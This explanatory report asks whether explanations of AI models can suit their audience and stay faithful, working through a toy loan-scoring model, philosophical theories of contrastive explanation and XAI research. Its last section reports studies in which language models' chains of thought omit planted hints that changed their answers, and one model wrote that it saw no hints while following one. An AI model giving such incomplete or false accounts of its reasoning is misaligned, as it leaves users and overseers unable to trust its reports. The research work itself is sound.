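# Can an explanation of an AI model be tailored to its audience and still be faithful to the model's computation?

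## What the two demands are

An AI model takes an input, such as a loan application or a question in a chat window, and returns an output. People who act on the output or are affected by it often want to know what produced it. The medical program MYCIN already had an explanation component in the 1970s (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Today, researchers in the field of explainable AI, or XAI, develop methods for explaining models' outputs.

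An explanation has to suit the person who receives it, and it has to report what in the model actually produced the output. US credit law makes both demands of the letter a lender sends when it turns down an applicant. The letter must state the "principal reasons" for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find two purposes behind the letter. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. They also wanted applicants to understand where they fell short, so that they could improve the application or correct an error in it. Whether tailoring an explanation to its reader makes it less accurate is a question for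 every kind of model, not just those used in lending.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Most models in use are too large to follow with pencil and paper. A toy model is not, and it has the advantage that anyone can mark an explanation of it right or wrong. It scores an application like this:

score = income in thousands + 2 × years at address − 10 × missed payments

A score of 50 or more means approval, 40 to 49 means review by a member of staff, and anything below 40 means refusal. Ana has an income of 40 thousand, 3 years at her address and 1 missed payment. Her score is 40 + 6 − 10 = 36, so she is refused. Ben has an income of 42 thousand, 4 years at his address and no missed payments. His score is 42 + 8 = 50, just enough for approval.

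The model's computation is everything that happens between the application and the verdict. In this example, that is two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison with the cut-offs. In *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues describe every machine-learning model as a chain of steps, each of which transforms the result of the step before. In a neural network, the steps are its layers.

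Nobody chose what the middle steps of a neural network stand for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can read every number in a network and rerun any calculation exactly without knowing how the network solves its task. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical implementation. Researchers can inspect all of a neural network's implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications, but people who ask what a network computed are asking about the goal and the algorithm.

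### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how far it pushed the output. Ana's numbers are +40 for income, +6 for her years at the address and −10 for the missed payment, measured from an application with a zero in every field. Most models do not just add up the effects of separate features, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to handle this. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a version for refusal letters, which Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail. The procedure starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, and records how much the score changes. It averages the changes over every possible order of switching, and the factors with the largest averages go into the letter.

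A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, together with the output the model would have given for it. With no missed payment, Ana would have scored 46 and gone to manual review; with an income of 54 thousand, she would have scored 50 and got the loan. She can use both statements without seeing the formula. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

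Language models can also give explanations in prose. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, and people usually read it as the model's reasoning. It could have influenced the answer, but only experiments can show whether it did. A post-hoc rationale is written after the answer, too late to have influenced it. (Many papers also call Shapley-type methods "post hoc", but in a different sense, because an analyst applies them to a finished model.)

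Most users see a reasoning summary instead of either of these. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the reasoning text that Claude models return is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers developers an optional summary. A reasoning summary is two steps removed from the computation. It may misreport the chain of thought, which may itself misreport what the model did.

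### Faithful and plausible

The standard definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces people. (Researchers on text generation also call a text "faithful" when its source document supports it, a sense that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps apart from faithfulness about reasoning. A reasoning summary can be perfectly faithful to its source, the chain of thought, and still mislead about the model.)

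Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment. That sounds right because lenders dislike missed payments, but it is false because her application would have gone to manual review instead. Now suppose the lender tells her that one missed payment weighs as much as five years at the same address. That is exactly true of the model but sounds arbitrary.

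Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. In their view, human ratings measure only plausibility. Researchers still often use plausibility to evaluate explanation methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new methods: of the 181 with some quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. Researchers usually measure it by checking how much the features that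 a method picks out overlap with the ones that human annotators marked.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the computation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a critic can therefore find a counterexample to practically any method, so they think a yes-or-no standard is useless. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task, or for inputs close to a given one. For example, the rule of thumb "nobody with a missed payment gets approved" holds for Ana and every other applicant to the toy lender with an income below 50 thousand and no more than five years at their address. It fails for an applicant with an income of 60 thousand and one missed payment.

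### Faithful to what?

A degree of faithfulness means little unless we say what the explanation is faithful to. A second lender could use a program that never computes a score. It would instead work out the income an applicant needs, in thousands, as 50 − 2 × years at address + 10 × missed payments, and compare that with the income on the form. Ana would need 54 thousand and fall 14 thousand short. If a shortfall of more than 10 thousand means refusal and a smaller one means manual review, the second program gives every applicant the same verdict as the first. The point that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour is central to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026).

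Now suppose the first lender tells Ana that its program worked out a required income of 54 thousand and found hers too low. This explanation gives the right output for every possible applicant but describes the wrong steps. It meets the standard Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which requires that the explanation and the model yield the same outputs. It fails what they call explanatory faithfulness, which requires that each stage of the explanation closely match what the model has computed at the corresponding layer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts a behavioural standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. That is probably enough for Ana, who wants a loan, but an engineer who has to repair the program needs to know the steps.

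An explanation that names the behaviour can still be ambiguous. "Ana was refused because of a missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, which is true, since without it she would have gone to manual review. It could also mean that a missed payment is enough for a refusal, which is false, since Ben would score 40 with one missed payment and go to manual review. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures of faithfulness differ in the same way. Some test whether the output depends on the features in the explanation, while others test whether those features are enough to produce it, and two such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification until someone settles what the explanation claims.

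Whether an explanation is faithful depends partly on what the listener takes from it. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied text classifiers that work in two stages: one component highlights some words, and another classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the highlights as faithful by construction, because the second component sees nothing else. Readers assume that the meaning of the highlighted words determined the decision. But Jacovi and Goldberg could predict the classifiers' decisions better than chance from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On one task where guessing gives 25%, they were right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the classifier. They acknowledge that this does not prove the classifiers used the pattern, but the usual definition of faithfulness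 does not rule it out. They also require that the causal story be true and that it be the one people take from the explanation.

### What tailoring covers

Some definitions of explainability include the audience. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls an AI system explainable, given an audience, if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The definition's only demand for accuracy is in the words "its functioning". *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) gives a more concrete example, in which the same diagnosis from an X-ray has to be explained to three people. A radiologist needs the visual features, another physician needs the interpretation, and a developer needs the weights and activations.

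An explanation is tailored when someone chooses the question it answers, its content, its level of detail or its wording to fit what a particular listener knows, believes or wants to do. Tailoring covers at least six different operations.

1. Choosing the question. Martens and colleagues note that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. The first is about the model and the second about the world.
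2. Starting from the listener's beliefs. Ana may think that only income counts. That is her mental model, her own picture of how the system works, and the lender can begin there and correct it.
3. Leaving things out. The lender can mention the missed payment and skip the years at the address. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fitting the size and complexity of an explanation to its audience, and concedes that lower complexity is sometimes at odds with fidelity to the model.
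4. Changing the vocabulary. "Your repayment record" can stand in for "a coefficient of −10". *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) wants systems to adapt vocabulary, conceptual depth and language to each user. Plainer words need not mean fewer of them: the instructions to an AI assistant in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) call for less jargon and more detail for novices, and for brevity with experts.
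5. Changing the tone. The same reasons can come with an apology or without one. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) separates the evidence that an explanation cites from the manner of its delivery, and reports mixed findings on the manner: formal or humorous wording influenced decisions in one earlier study, while a rational or an empathetic style made no significant difference in another. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) compares five tones, and participants who got the same tone still responded to it differently.
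6. Replacing the real reasons with welcome ones. The lender could blame Ana's short time in her job, which she might find easier to accept. The formula has no term for it. Martens and colleagues give nearly the same example of an unfaithful explanation, a letter that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it.

Only the sixth operation conflicts with faithfulness by definition, because a reason that played no part in the computation cannot accurately describe it. This report examines whether the other five also reduce accuracy. Some examples suggest that they do, and others suggest that they don't.

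One harmless way to tailor an explanation is to reorder its sentences without changing their wording. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) gave 122 people explanations of recommendations and varied only the order of the six sentences. Readers answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed a profile of how they had interpreted earlier texts, compared with 66.0% when it followed another person's profile. The sentences covered matters such as price and availability, so readers better understood the offer, not the recommender.

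Leaving things out looks more dangerous. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The lender deliberately withholds a second counterfactual, that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Everything she is told is true of the model, but she has no way of knowing that her sex decided the outcome.

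## Settling which question the listener is asking

Ana asks the lender, "Why did you refuse me?" The lender can't answer well without knowing what she is comparing the refusal with. She may be asking why she didn't get the loan she was counting on, why no member of staff looked at her application first, as she expected, or why she was refused when Ben, who earns barely more than she does, got his loan. These are different questions, and their true answers differ. Philosophers developed a theory of such questions long before machine learning researchers needed one, mostly using examples from science and daily life.

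### Why this rather than that

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it. If it is on "apple", the question is why he chose that fruit over the others in the garden. If it is on "eat", the question may be why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the question about eating but a poor one to the question about the apple, since other fruit would also have satisfied his hunger.

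Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives behind a why-question its contrast class. The alternatives that did not happen are the foils, a term that *Explanation's Many Contrasts* also uses. Speakers seldom state their foils, because the conversation usually makes them obvious. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) applies the same idea to the psychology of explanation. On Hilton's account, people compare an event with a case in which it did not happen and cite the factor that differs between the two.

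The formal version of van Fraassen's theory appears in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a reprinted part of the same book. It identifies a why-question with three components, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P is the topic, the fact to explain. Here, the lender refused Ana.
- X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. The lender could have refused Ana's application, sent it to review or approved it.
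- R is the relevance relation, which settles what kind of thing counts as a reason.

The relevance relation is the least obvious of these. Van Fraassen illustrates it with a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. That reply is useful if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, but rude if he wanted to know whether they were expecting company. Ana's question is ambiguous in the same way. "Because your score was 36" and "because lenders lose money on people who miss payments" are different kinds of reasons, and only the score is part of the model's computation.

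An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". According to van Fraassen, anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is a reason of the kind requested. The question presupposes that P is true and the alternatives are false, so it has no true answer if either presupposition is wrong. Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her and not her neighbour Dev, when in fact it refused Dev too. The honest response is to correct her. A chatbot that accepts her premise and cites her missed payment gives her an unfaithful explanation, even though the missed payment did lower her score.

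### Which cause made the difference

Ana's score depended on everything she entered on the form. In *Making a Difference* (1993), Peter Lipton asks which of an event's many causes explain it, and his answer draws on the controlled experiment. To explain why something happened in one case and not in another, we should cite a cause that was present in the first case and had no counterpart in the second. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, if those years had no drought. It does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. India's failure to build up food reserves may explain that difference. The drought is a cause of the famine in both comparisons, but whether it explains the famine depends on the foil, the case with which we compare it.

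Lipton rejects two rival accounts. In the first, we explain the event and then point out that it ruled out the foil. But we can explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, by saying that only Smith had syphilis, even though Smith's paresis did not rule out Jones's. In the second, proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, we cite a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979, and he explained this by his invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass Lewis's test even if Oxford had also invited him, though it would then no longer explain his choice. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases.

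Lipton's account works most smoothly when both cases really happened, as with Ana and Ben. He admits that it is harder to apply when the foil never happened. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. The question "Why did the lender refuse me rather than review my application?" raises the same difficulty. To answer it, we have to say what would have been different beforehand if the lender had reviewed the application. Lipton calls such a statement a backward counterfactual and notes that it tends to be vague, because many histories could have led to the other outcome.

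This is easier with a model than with a famine, because anyone who can run the model can change the application, check the output, and repeat this as often as they like. Each run gives the output for one changed input, and by searching through many runs they can find which changes would have led to the foil.

### One refusal, three answers

The toy lender is simple enough that we can do this by hand. Ana (40 thousand, 3 years, 1 missed payment) scored 36, and Ben (42 thousand, 4 years, no missed payments) scored 50.

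| Ana's question | Answer | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me rather than review my application? | The missed payment | Without it, 40 + 6 = 46, and review starts at 40 |
| Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve the loan? | Too low an income, given the other entries | Without the missed payment she still has only 46; with an income of 54 thousand, 54 + 6 − 10 = 50 |
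| Why did the lender refuse me and approve Ben? | Mostly the missed payment | Of the 14 points between them, 10 come from the missed payment, 2 from income and 2 from years at the address |

Without the missed payment, Ana's application would have gone to review instead of being refused. That change alone would not have got it approved, even though the missed payment accounts for most of the gap between her and Ben. These statements don't conflict, because they answer different questions about the same computation. The lender can choose the question to suit Ana without losing accuracy, as long as it answers that question and she knows which one it is.

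Ana may not know which question she is asking. Lipton suspects that when people ask "why Smith and not Jones?", they often want to know about Smith alone and use Jones as a stand-in for how things might have gone for Smith. Likewise, Ana may mention Ben because she wants to know how to get the loan. If the lender tells her that most of the gap between her and Ben comes from her missed payment, the lender would be correct, but she may conclude that she would have got the loan without it. In fact, her application would have gone to review.

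The missed payment accounts for 10 of the 14 points between Ben's score and Ana's, but the verdict doesn't divide up in the same way. Ben is exactly at the cut-off, so he needed every one of his advantages over Ana to be approved. With either her income or her years at the address he would have scored 48, and with her missed payment he would have scored 40. Any one of these changes would have sent his application to review. "Mostly the missed payment" is therefore a correct explanation of the difference in score, but an explanation of Ben's approval has to include all three differences. Lipton lists contrasts that involve several differences among the problems his account does not settle.

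A different comparison would remove the missed payment from the answer. Suppose another applicant, Cora, has an income of 54 thousand, 3 years at her address and 1 missed payment. She scores 50 and gets the loan. Income explains the whole difference between her and Ana, and the missed payment explains none of it, because they both have one. A lender that didn't want to discuss missed payments could bring up Cora instead of Ben without saying anything false. Whoever picks the foil largely decides what the listener learns, which is a good reason to let the listener pick it.

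### Is the audience part of the explanation?

One could object that the real explanation of Ana's refusal is the formula together with her application, and that the three answers are just extracts from it for different readers. Many philosophers hold a similar view. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes several senses of "explain". A lecturer explains to a class how nerve cells fire. The flow of sodium and potassium ions also explains how they fire, and would do so even if nobody had ever lectured on it. Craver thinks a theory of explanation has to start from this second sense, and he describes questions about communication as "downstream". He imagines a lecturer who teaches that the nerve signal comes from black holes inside the cell. The explanation is false even though the lecturer has communicated it successfully, since the students understand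 it and repeat it in the exam.

Craver quotes Wesley Salmon, who held that explanations exist whether or not anyone discovers them and have no "pragmatic dimensions". Michael Strevens makes the point with a simile. On his view, a philosopher of explanation studies the conventions of communication only as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly. (His remark is the foil for Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, who build a formal theory that starts from the conversation.)

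Van Fraassen denies that there is a complete explanation from which shorter ones can be extracted. He argues that information becomes an explanation only when it answers a question, and that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information but never ask a question. He borrows an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a death on the road. A physician would blame haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thinks that in a certain sense these answers can't be combined, because the planner asks what a clearer view would have changed with the same brakes, while the carriage-builder asks what better brakes would have changed with the shrubbery still there.

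The same difference in outlook can arise with the toy lender. Ana takes the formula as given and asks about her application, but an auditor might do the reverse. If a missed payment lowered the score by 5 points instead of 10, Ana would have scored 41 and gone to review, so the auditor can correctly say that the weight on missed payments kept her from getting a review.

Other philosophers give the audience an even larger role. Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation*, treats an explanation as the product of an act of explaining, and holds that nobody can evaluate the explanation without considering that act. Angela Potochnik (2016), in *Scientific Explanation*, agrees with him that what counts as a good explanation depends on the explainer and the audience, and argues that they influence more than the choice of topic and foil.

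Potochnik's example is food sharing among vampire bats. Bats that have fed regurgitate some blood for bats that have not. Suppose two biologists both ask why the bats share food selectively rather than not sharing at all. One is interested in natural selection and wants to hear that sharers benefit when others later share with them, because a bat that fails to feed may starve. The other wants to know how the habit spreads through the population, whether by genes or by learning. Their questions have the same topic and foil but need different answers. Potochnik adds that an explanation combining both accounts would be worse for either biologist. She even considers it incorrect, because it would suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats pass the habit on.

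That last step seems too strong, at least for the loan model. If the lender sent Ana all three of her entries with their weights, the letter would not suggest any dependence that isn't there, but it might still not help her. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke, and an owner who is told everything that causes the smoke. Many of those causes also make the car run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would be more useful for repairing it.

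Potochnik and Craver disagree over the word "explanation", but what they agree on matters more to someone who has to explain a model. Potochnik grants that an explanation must reflect what is responsible for the thing it explains, and Craver grants that a perfectly accurate lecture can leave its audience confused. Both accept that the model's computation determines which answers are true, and that the listener's interests determine which of those answers responds to the question.

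### Can anything explain anything?

If context decides what counts as a reason, it is unclear which reasons could be ruled out. Kitcher and Salmon raise this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and let the relevance relation R be astral influence. A true description of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer by definition. Similarly, "because you were born in November" would explain Ana's refusal if she was born in November and the conversation admitted astrological reasons. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that without restrictions on R, almost anything can explain almost anything. They also think that adding restrictions would not rescue van Fraassen's theory, because it would still not solve the traditional problems of explanation it was meant to resolve.

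Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had restricted R from the start. In his book, context only narrows down the factors that are already relevant according to accepted science. Astrology is not accepted science, so he can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do. Lloyd and Anderson add that scientific theories are our only means of finding out what is objectively relevant.

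Their reply deals with the astrologer, but it ties relevance to what a community believes. In another of their examples, someone asks two people why one subject in a study developed lung cancer, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. The first person isn't entitled to reject the question just because a tarot reader has dismissed smoking as a cause, but the second could reject it if they justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking was irrelevant.

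With a model, we can restrict R more firmly, to actual dependence in the computation, so that a factor counts as a reason only if changing it would change what the model computes. Ana's score would still be 36 if she had a different birthday or had spent a different length of time in her job. We can check this by changing either entry and running the program again, without a theory of astrology or employment.

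This test also excludes factors that predict refusals without contributing to them. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments with low admission rates. Once we know that an applicant, Janet, applied to the history department, knowing that she is a woman doesn't help us predict her chances. Similarly, if the toy lender's tenants have usually lived at their address for less time than owners, renting will predict refusal. But a tenant and an owner with the same three entries get the same score, so renting does not contribute to the refusal.

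Fixing R as dependence rules out invented reasons, but the explainer still has several decisions to make. One is whether to explain the score or the verdict. An applicant with an income of 20 thousand, no time at their address and 1 missed payment scores 10. Without the missed payment, they would score 20, which still means refusal. The missed payment therefore lowered this applicant's score by 10 points but did not change the verdict.

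The explainer also has to choose among several changes that would each have produced the foil. Ana's application would have gone to review if she had not missed a payment, if her income had been 44 thousand, or if she had been at her address for 5 years. Nothing in the formula makes one of these *the* reason. Van Fraassen's rules for grading answers don't help much. An answer gets the highest marks if, together with the relevant background, it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. "She had one missed payment" and "her income was 40 thousand" each do so if we treat the formula and the other two entries as background. He admits he can say little about how to select the background and leaves it to context.

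A lender may have sensible reasons to cite the missed payment. For example, most applicants might have no missed payments, or Ana might have no way to raise her income. The model computed neither of these facts. The lender can use them to choose among true answers, but it would be unfaithful to tell Ana that the missed payment weighed more in the model's decision because of them.

With a neural network, researchers have to establish by experiment what the output depended on, and their claim is only as reliable as the experiment.

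### Foils in AI systems

Designers of AI systems ran into the problem of ambiguous questions in the 1980s. Expert systems, which reasoned with explicit rules, typically offered two explanation commands. "How?" displayed the rule that had set a value, and "why?" displayed the rule the program was currently examining. In *Simple Explanations and Reasoning*, a paper that grew out of a 1988 workshop, Daniel Rochowiak objected that displaying a rule might explain why someone would think a machine part had failed, but not why the part failed.

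Rochowiak's own design drew on van Fraassen. A user who asks why part 234 failed must first refine the question, for example to why this part failed rather than part 123, or why it failed rather than continuing to work. The system then checks the question's assumptions and corrects any that are false. The user also says whether the question is about the program's inference or about the machine. The system builds an explanation only after these steps, either by comparing the two parts or by tracing the chain of events that led to the failure. Two students built a preliminary prototype that lacked some elements of the design.

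Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduced many explainable AI researchers to the idea that people's explanations are contrastive. Drawing on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller also reported that people select a few causes instead of listing all of them, and that explaining is a social activity, much like a conversation. His survey influenced much of the later work on explanations that suit people.

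Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues turned the contrast into a measurement in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). They worked with text classifiers whose last step computes a score for every label. If h is the model's internal representation of the text, a vector of numbers, and each label has a vector of weights w, the score is the product w·h. Whether the actual label beats a given foil depends only on the difference between their scores:

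(w_actual − w_foil)·h

The method keeps the part of h that lies along this difference and discards the rest. It then tests which words or concepts in the input affect what remains. If a model classifies a biography as a surgeon's, the explanation for why it chose "surgeon" over "physician" can differ from the explanation for why it chose "surgeon" over "teacher". For example, a mention of a hospital might matter a great deal when the alternative is "teacher" but hardly at all when it is "physician". Here, the contrast makes the explanation both easier to follow and more exact about the model, because it excludes anything that raises both labels' scores equally.

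People may not generally prefer short contrastive explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) gave 698 people in the United States one of six written scenarios about an AI decision and asked them to rank six explanations of it. The scenarios covered a refused loan, a delayed journey, two medical results and two film recommendations. Overall, participants rated a "complete" explanation, which listed all the causes, highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust.

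The refused loan was the exception, where the two most popular explanations were a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had the opposite outcome. For the delayed journey, a comparison with the driver's usual trips did about as well as the complete explanation. People seem to have liked foils that fitted their situations. A refused applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a late driver wonders what is different today.

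These are preferences about written scenarios, so they don't show whether a contrastive answer helps people learn what a model did. Some participants also judged explanations by whether they cited a factor the participants already considered important. In the loan scenario, employment and annual income each came up 17 times in the comments, with remarks such as "income matters". Participants also ranked ready-made explanations instead of asking their own questions. They saw the same six texts whether they wanted to know about approval or about another applicant, so a low ranking could mean either a bad explanation or a good answer to a question the participant didn't have.

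Answering several questions together would avoid having to guess which one the listener is asking. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) opens with a developer and a regulator who study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. The paper argues against both searching for a single better explanation and producing separate ones for separate audiences. It proposes "hospitable interpretability", in which a record of the decision gives a separate, labeled answer to each of several legitimate questions. The answers should all be drawn from the same decision, and the record should show where they diverge.

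For Ana, such a record could contain her three entries, what each contributed to her score, and the two cut-offs. It would also give the answers about review, approval and Ben, each under its own question. She would see that the missed payment kept her from a review but was not the only thing that kept her from the loan, and the lender could not answer an easier question than hers without her noticing. Somebody would still have to decide which questions are legitimate, and Ben might object to having his income disclosed to Ana.

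## Checking the model's own account against its computation

Before the lender can tailor an explanation to Ana, it has to know what produced the refusal. With the toy formula, it can work that out quickly. When a language model makes the decision, nobody can read the reasons from its numbers, and the easiest source to use is the text the model writes. Many researchers treat that text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

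Suppose the lender replaces its program with a language model, puts the formula in the model's instructions and has it write out its reasoning before each verdict. For Ana, the model writes that 40 + 6 = 46, that 46 − 10 = 36, and that 36 is below 40, so the verdict is refusal. Every line is correct, but the refusal may not have depended on any of them. Something else on the form could have caused the refusal, and the model could have written out the calculation only because its instructions required one. To find out, researchers change the input and check whether the written reasoning reports the effect, change the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes, or examine the model's internals.

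### Planting a cue in the input

Suppose the model is run twice on Ana's application. With the form as she filled it in, the model refuses the loan. The second run adds only a line saying that a senior colleague believes the lender should approve it. If the model then approves the loan, the added line is almost certainly the cause, because nothing else is different. If the model's reasoning now cites Ana's steady income as a strength and never mentions the colleague, it leaves out what changed the decision.

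In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design to test two language models of the time on 13 sets of reasoning problems. In one condition, the user's message suggested an answer. In another, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The reasoning almost never mentioned the cue and instead gave other reasons for the wrong option. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people use this result but accepts that it rules out the simplest causal picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

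In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an account did not show that it was complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier findings in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while its answer followed one.

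The largest version of the test so far covers twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For each question, Young picked a wrong answer at random and pointed to it in six ways:

- a Stanford professor believes it is correct;
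- the model chose it in a previous conversation;
- tags in the question's metadata give it as the answer;
- the automated grader expects it;
- someone found it through unauthorized access to the answer key;
- it always appears as the first option.

The five text hints changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the reasoning texts in these cases as presenting the hint as something the answer depended on. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

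The reasoning acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. It acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and the grader's expectation in 77.7%, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Young suggests that models may have learned in training to flag ethical violations, though the experiment did not test this. A colleague's recommendation on Ana's file resembles the professor's opinion, so a model's own account is fairly likely to omit its influence.

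### How much acknowledgment is enough

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judges used different criteria. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), examined how much the criterion alone can matter by scoring the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also judged the texts the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone, judging every text, gave the 69.7% reported above.

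Most of the disagreement was about what counts as an acknowledgment. Suppose the model writes: "A colleague recommends approval. Ana has a steady income and three years at her address. Approve." A search for the word "colleague" counts this as faithful. A judge that requires the text to show that the recommendation decided the matter would reject it, because it gives other reasons. For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel counted 883 texts as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened for only 2.

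The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B came first with 98.9% by the phrase search and panel, but seventh with 68.3% by Claude Sonnet 4. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Young recommends reporting a range rather than treating any one classifier as correct. The stricter standard is more useful for checking an account of a single decision, because Ana would learn little from a letter that mentioned the colleague in passing and then gave her income as the reason.

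### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain a planted answer, so these tests might exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting answers. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and excluded pairs where the same answer could be correct for both. A model that argues for "no" both times cannot be basing both answers on a consistent rule for comparing X and Y.

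In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. A reader who saw only one of these arguments would have no reason to suspect it.

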